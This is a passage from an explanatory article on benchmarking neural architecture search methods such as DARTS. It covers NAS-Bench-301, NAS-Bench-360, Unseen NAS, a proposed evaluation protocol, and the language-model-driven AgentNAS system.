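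Researchers have already used NAS-Bench-301 to correct one published conclusion. Earlier researchers had run local search in the DARTS space for 11.8 GPU-days and found that it did badly. Simulated runs on the benchmark, which took seconds, suggested that local search would go from the worst method to one of the best if it ran ten times as long. Zela, Siems and colleagues then confirmed this with real training.

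Researchers who use DARTS still have to run the search, but after every epoch they can look up the cell it would return. This would reveal a collapse that does not show in the supernet's validation loss.

The predicted score is the validation accuracy of a network with 8 cells and 32 channels after 100 epochs of training, so it is closer to accuracy after a short retraining than to final test accuracy. Shallow cells did slightly better in this setup, and Zela, Siems and colleagues suggest that longer training might favour deeper ones.

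The predictions are also least reliable for good architectures, which matter most in a search. The two best models ranked a mixed set of architectures well, with a sparse Kendall's tau of about 0.82. When the researchers trained the models without data from BANANAS, a search method that mostly visits good architectures, and then tested them on that data, tau fell to about 0.6.

Models trained without data from DARTS searches correctly predicted that cells full of skip connections would be poor, but overestimated their accuracy. Adding such cells to the training data improved their predictions. A new search method may fail in a way that the data doesn't cover, so researchers should still train some of the cells it finds and measure their accuracy directly.

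### A search space with larger differences

Zhang and Ding (2023) report in *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* that the narrow range of accuracies in the DARTS space already makes the scores in some recent studies less meaningful. They built a larger and harder version of the space, called LHD, and tested twelve methods under twelve conditions, including different discretisation rules. The code, chaoji90's *LHD*, runs searches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

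Rankings are more reproducible when the networks span a wider range of accuracies. In the DARTS space, two sets of training runs agree on which network is more accurate in roughly 75% of pairs. By a rough calculation, they would agree in about 85% if the true differences were twice as large and the noise stayed the same.

The wider range of accuracy has to include differences among good architectures. Adding a few terrible architectures would also widen the range, but it would only show which methods avoid them.

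### Other tasks and unseen datasets

Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) built *NAS-Bench-360*, a set of ten tasks, to test methods beyond the usual image datasets. Some of the tasks are far from ordinary image classification. They compared GAEA in the DARTS space with Wide ResNet, a hand-designed network, over three seeds. They gave the tuned version of Wide ResNet the same total compute budget as GAEA's search and retraining.

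The table shows four of the tasks. The figures are error rates, except for the fluid task, which uses relative error.

| Task | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, tuned | GAEA in the DARTS space |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 23.35% | 23.39% | 24.02% |
| Images projected onto a sphere | 85.77% | 75.46% | 48.23% |
| Predicting fluid flow | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.026 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 6.78% | 7.34% | 17.67% |

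GAEA had the best median rank of the general-purpose methods over all ten tasks, but it made more than twice as many errors as Wide ResNet on hand gestures and did very badly at recognising sounds. An average over tasks can hide such failures, so an evaluation should report each task separately.

The best architecture also depends on the task. Tu and colleagues trained all 15,625 NAS-Bench-201 architectures on the gesture and fluid tasks. The rankings did not correlate with the CIFAR-100 ranking, although rankings on different image datasets agree closely. DARTS often picked convolutions on the fluid task, but it collapsed to skip connections on images and gestures.

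Researchers become familiar with even a varied benchmark after using it for a while. Unseen NAS, which Geada and colleagues published in 2024, comes from a competition whose entrants could not see the evaluation datasets. One task is to predict the result of a chess game from a position, and another is to identify the author of a short text.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists results for seven of the competition benchmark's tasks. Random search in the DARTS space has an average error of 17.59%, compared with 17.63% for PC-DARTS and 19.19% for DrNAS. PC-DARTS beats random search on three tasks, loses on three and ties on one. Most of DrNAS's deficit comes from a single task. The results show no general advantage for gradient-based search on new data, though small differences mean little because the paper gives no ± values.

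### A protocol for testing a search method

The remedies above address different faults, and a full evaluation needs most of them. For a DARTS-like method on CIFAR-10, the steps could be:

1. Fix the search space, the final network size, the number of searches and the rule for choosing a cell before running anything. Publish these choices with the code and the seeds.
2. Split the 50,000 training images into 20,000 for updating w, 20,000 for updating α and 10,000 for making choices. Set the 10,000 test images aside.
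3. Tune the search's own settings using only the 10,000 selection images. Give random search the same tuning budget.
4. Run the search with many seeds and keep every resulting cell, including the bad ones.
5. Draw the same number of random cells. Also run random search with the same total compute as the method, and tune a hand-designed network with that budget.
6. Find good final training settings using a few cells from each method and the selection images. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, extend the range. Then use one recipe for all the cells.
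7. If the method normally keeps the best of several cells, choose that cell on the selection images. Apply the same rule to an equal number of random cells.
8. Train every cell from scratch on all 50,000 training images, and train the chosen cells several more times with new seeds. Measure each network on the test images once, after the last epoch, and change nothing afterwards.
9. Report the average and spread over searches separately from the spread over repeated training of one cell. Give the difference from each baseline with its standard error.
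10. Report the compute for tuning, searching, choosing and final training, along with the type of GPU.
11. Repeat the comparison in another search space and on a dataset that nobody used while developing the method.

Under step 8, a cell can train on images that were also used in its search. Confopt's split avoids this but leaves only half the training images for the final network. The ImageNet results suggest that this kind of reuse has a small effect, and the test images are new either way. A researcher who wants to rule out the effect completely can use confopt's split.

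The number of searches in step 4 depends on how small a difference the study needs to detect. With the standard deviation of 0.23 points found among random DARTS architectures, and one training run per cell, the difference between two averages of $n$ cells has a standard error of

$$0.23 \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For a difference of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error, $n$ must be about 5. For 0.15 points, roughly the advantage DARTS seems to have over random search with weight sharing, $n$ must be about 19. Even then, if the true difference were exactly 0.15 points, the measured difference would pass this threshold only about half the time.

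Comparing 19 DARTS cells with 19 random cells on one dataset takes 76 GPU-days before any tuning, if each search takes 1 GPU-day and each final training run takes 1.5. The DARTS cells take 47.5 of those GPU-days and the random cells take 28.5. The 38 final runs would take less than 4 GPU-days with networks the size of those in confopt. A practical compromise is to do most of the repetition with small networks or NAS-Bench-301, then confirm the main result with fewer full-size runs. Lindauer and Hutter recommend a similar combination.

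### Searches run by language models

Jeong, Kim and Kim's own system, AgentNAS, replaces the hand-made search space with one that a language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) writes for each task. The model generates up to 160 complete networks with training recipes, using the validation results of earlier networks to produce new ones. It then turns the best network into a template with interchangeable parts, and an evolutionary algorithm tests up to 160 combinations of those parts.

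Training every candidate in full would take too long, so AgentNAS still screens them with short runs. It trains each candidate for 30% of its planned epochs, with a limit of one GPU-hour. It then trains the eight with the best validation scores in full and selects the one that performs best on the validation data. More than a third of the successful short runs used at least 95% of the hour, so the time limit may disadvantage architectures that learn slowly.

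After the full training runs, Jeong and colleagues train the eight finalists again from scratch on the combined training and validation data. They test each network once, using the weights from the last epoch. They never feed the test scores back to the language model or the evolutionary algorithm, and they report the test score of the finalist they had already selected using the validation data.

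On the unseen datasets, they also hide each task's name and description from the language model. The model can still analyse the data, but it correctly identified only the chess task. This precaution matters because a language model's training data may include descriptions of public datasets.

AgentNAS beats the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks from NAS-Bench-360 and Unseen NAS, but each result comes from one run. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten seeds, and on all six the run in the main results was better than the ten-run average. For classifying images on a sphere, the error was 38.71% in the main run and 45.21% on average, though the average is still better than GAEA's 48.23%. For identifying the language of a word, the error was 0.49% in the main run and 2.10% on average, slightly worse than the earlier best of 2.08%.

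The published baselines also used different training recipes. To check the effect, Jeong and colleagues retrained their AgentNAS networks for the six tasks with the recipe used by einspace, an earlier method that builds networks from basic operations. AgentNAS still did better than einspace on four of the six, so its lead does not come only from better training.

AgentNAS needs much more compute than a supernet search. On CIFAR-100, it used 285 GPU-hours compared with 9.5 for GAEA, although GAEA ran on a faster type of GPU. Jeong and colleagues report that the 17 main runs cost $988 in total, including final training and the language model. This figure excludes the repeated seeds and the other control experiments.

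In their experiments, too, validation scores sometimes improved when test results did not. In the ten-seed runs, the evolutionary stage significantly lowered the test error on three of the six tasks. On hand gestures and language identification, it lowered the median validation error, but the average test error rose slightly. In the main run on language identification, the language model's search reduced the validation error, measured after short training, from 9.98% to 5.98%. But after full training, the network it finally selected had a higher test error (0.85%) than the first one it had proposed (0.32%).
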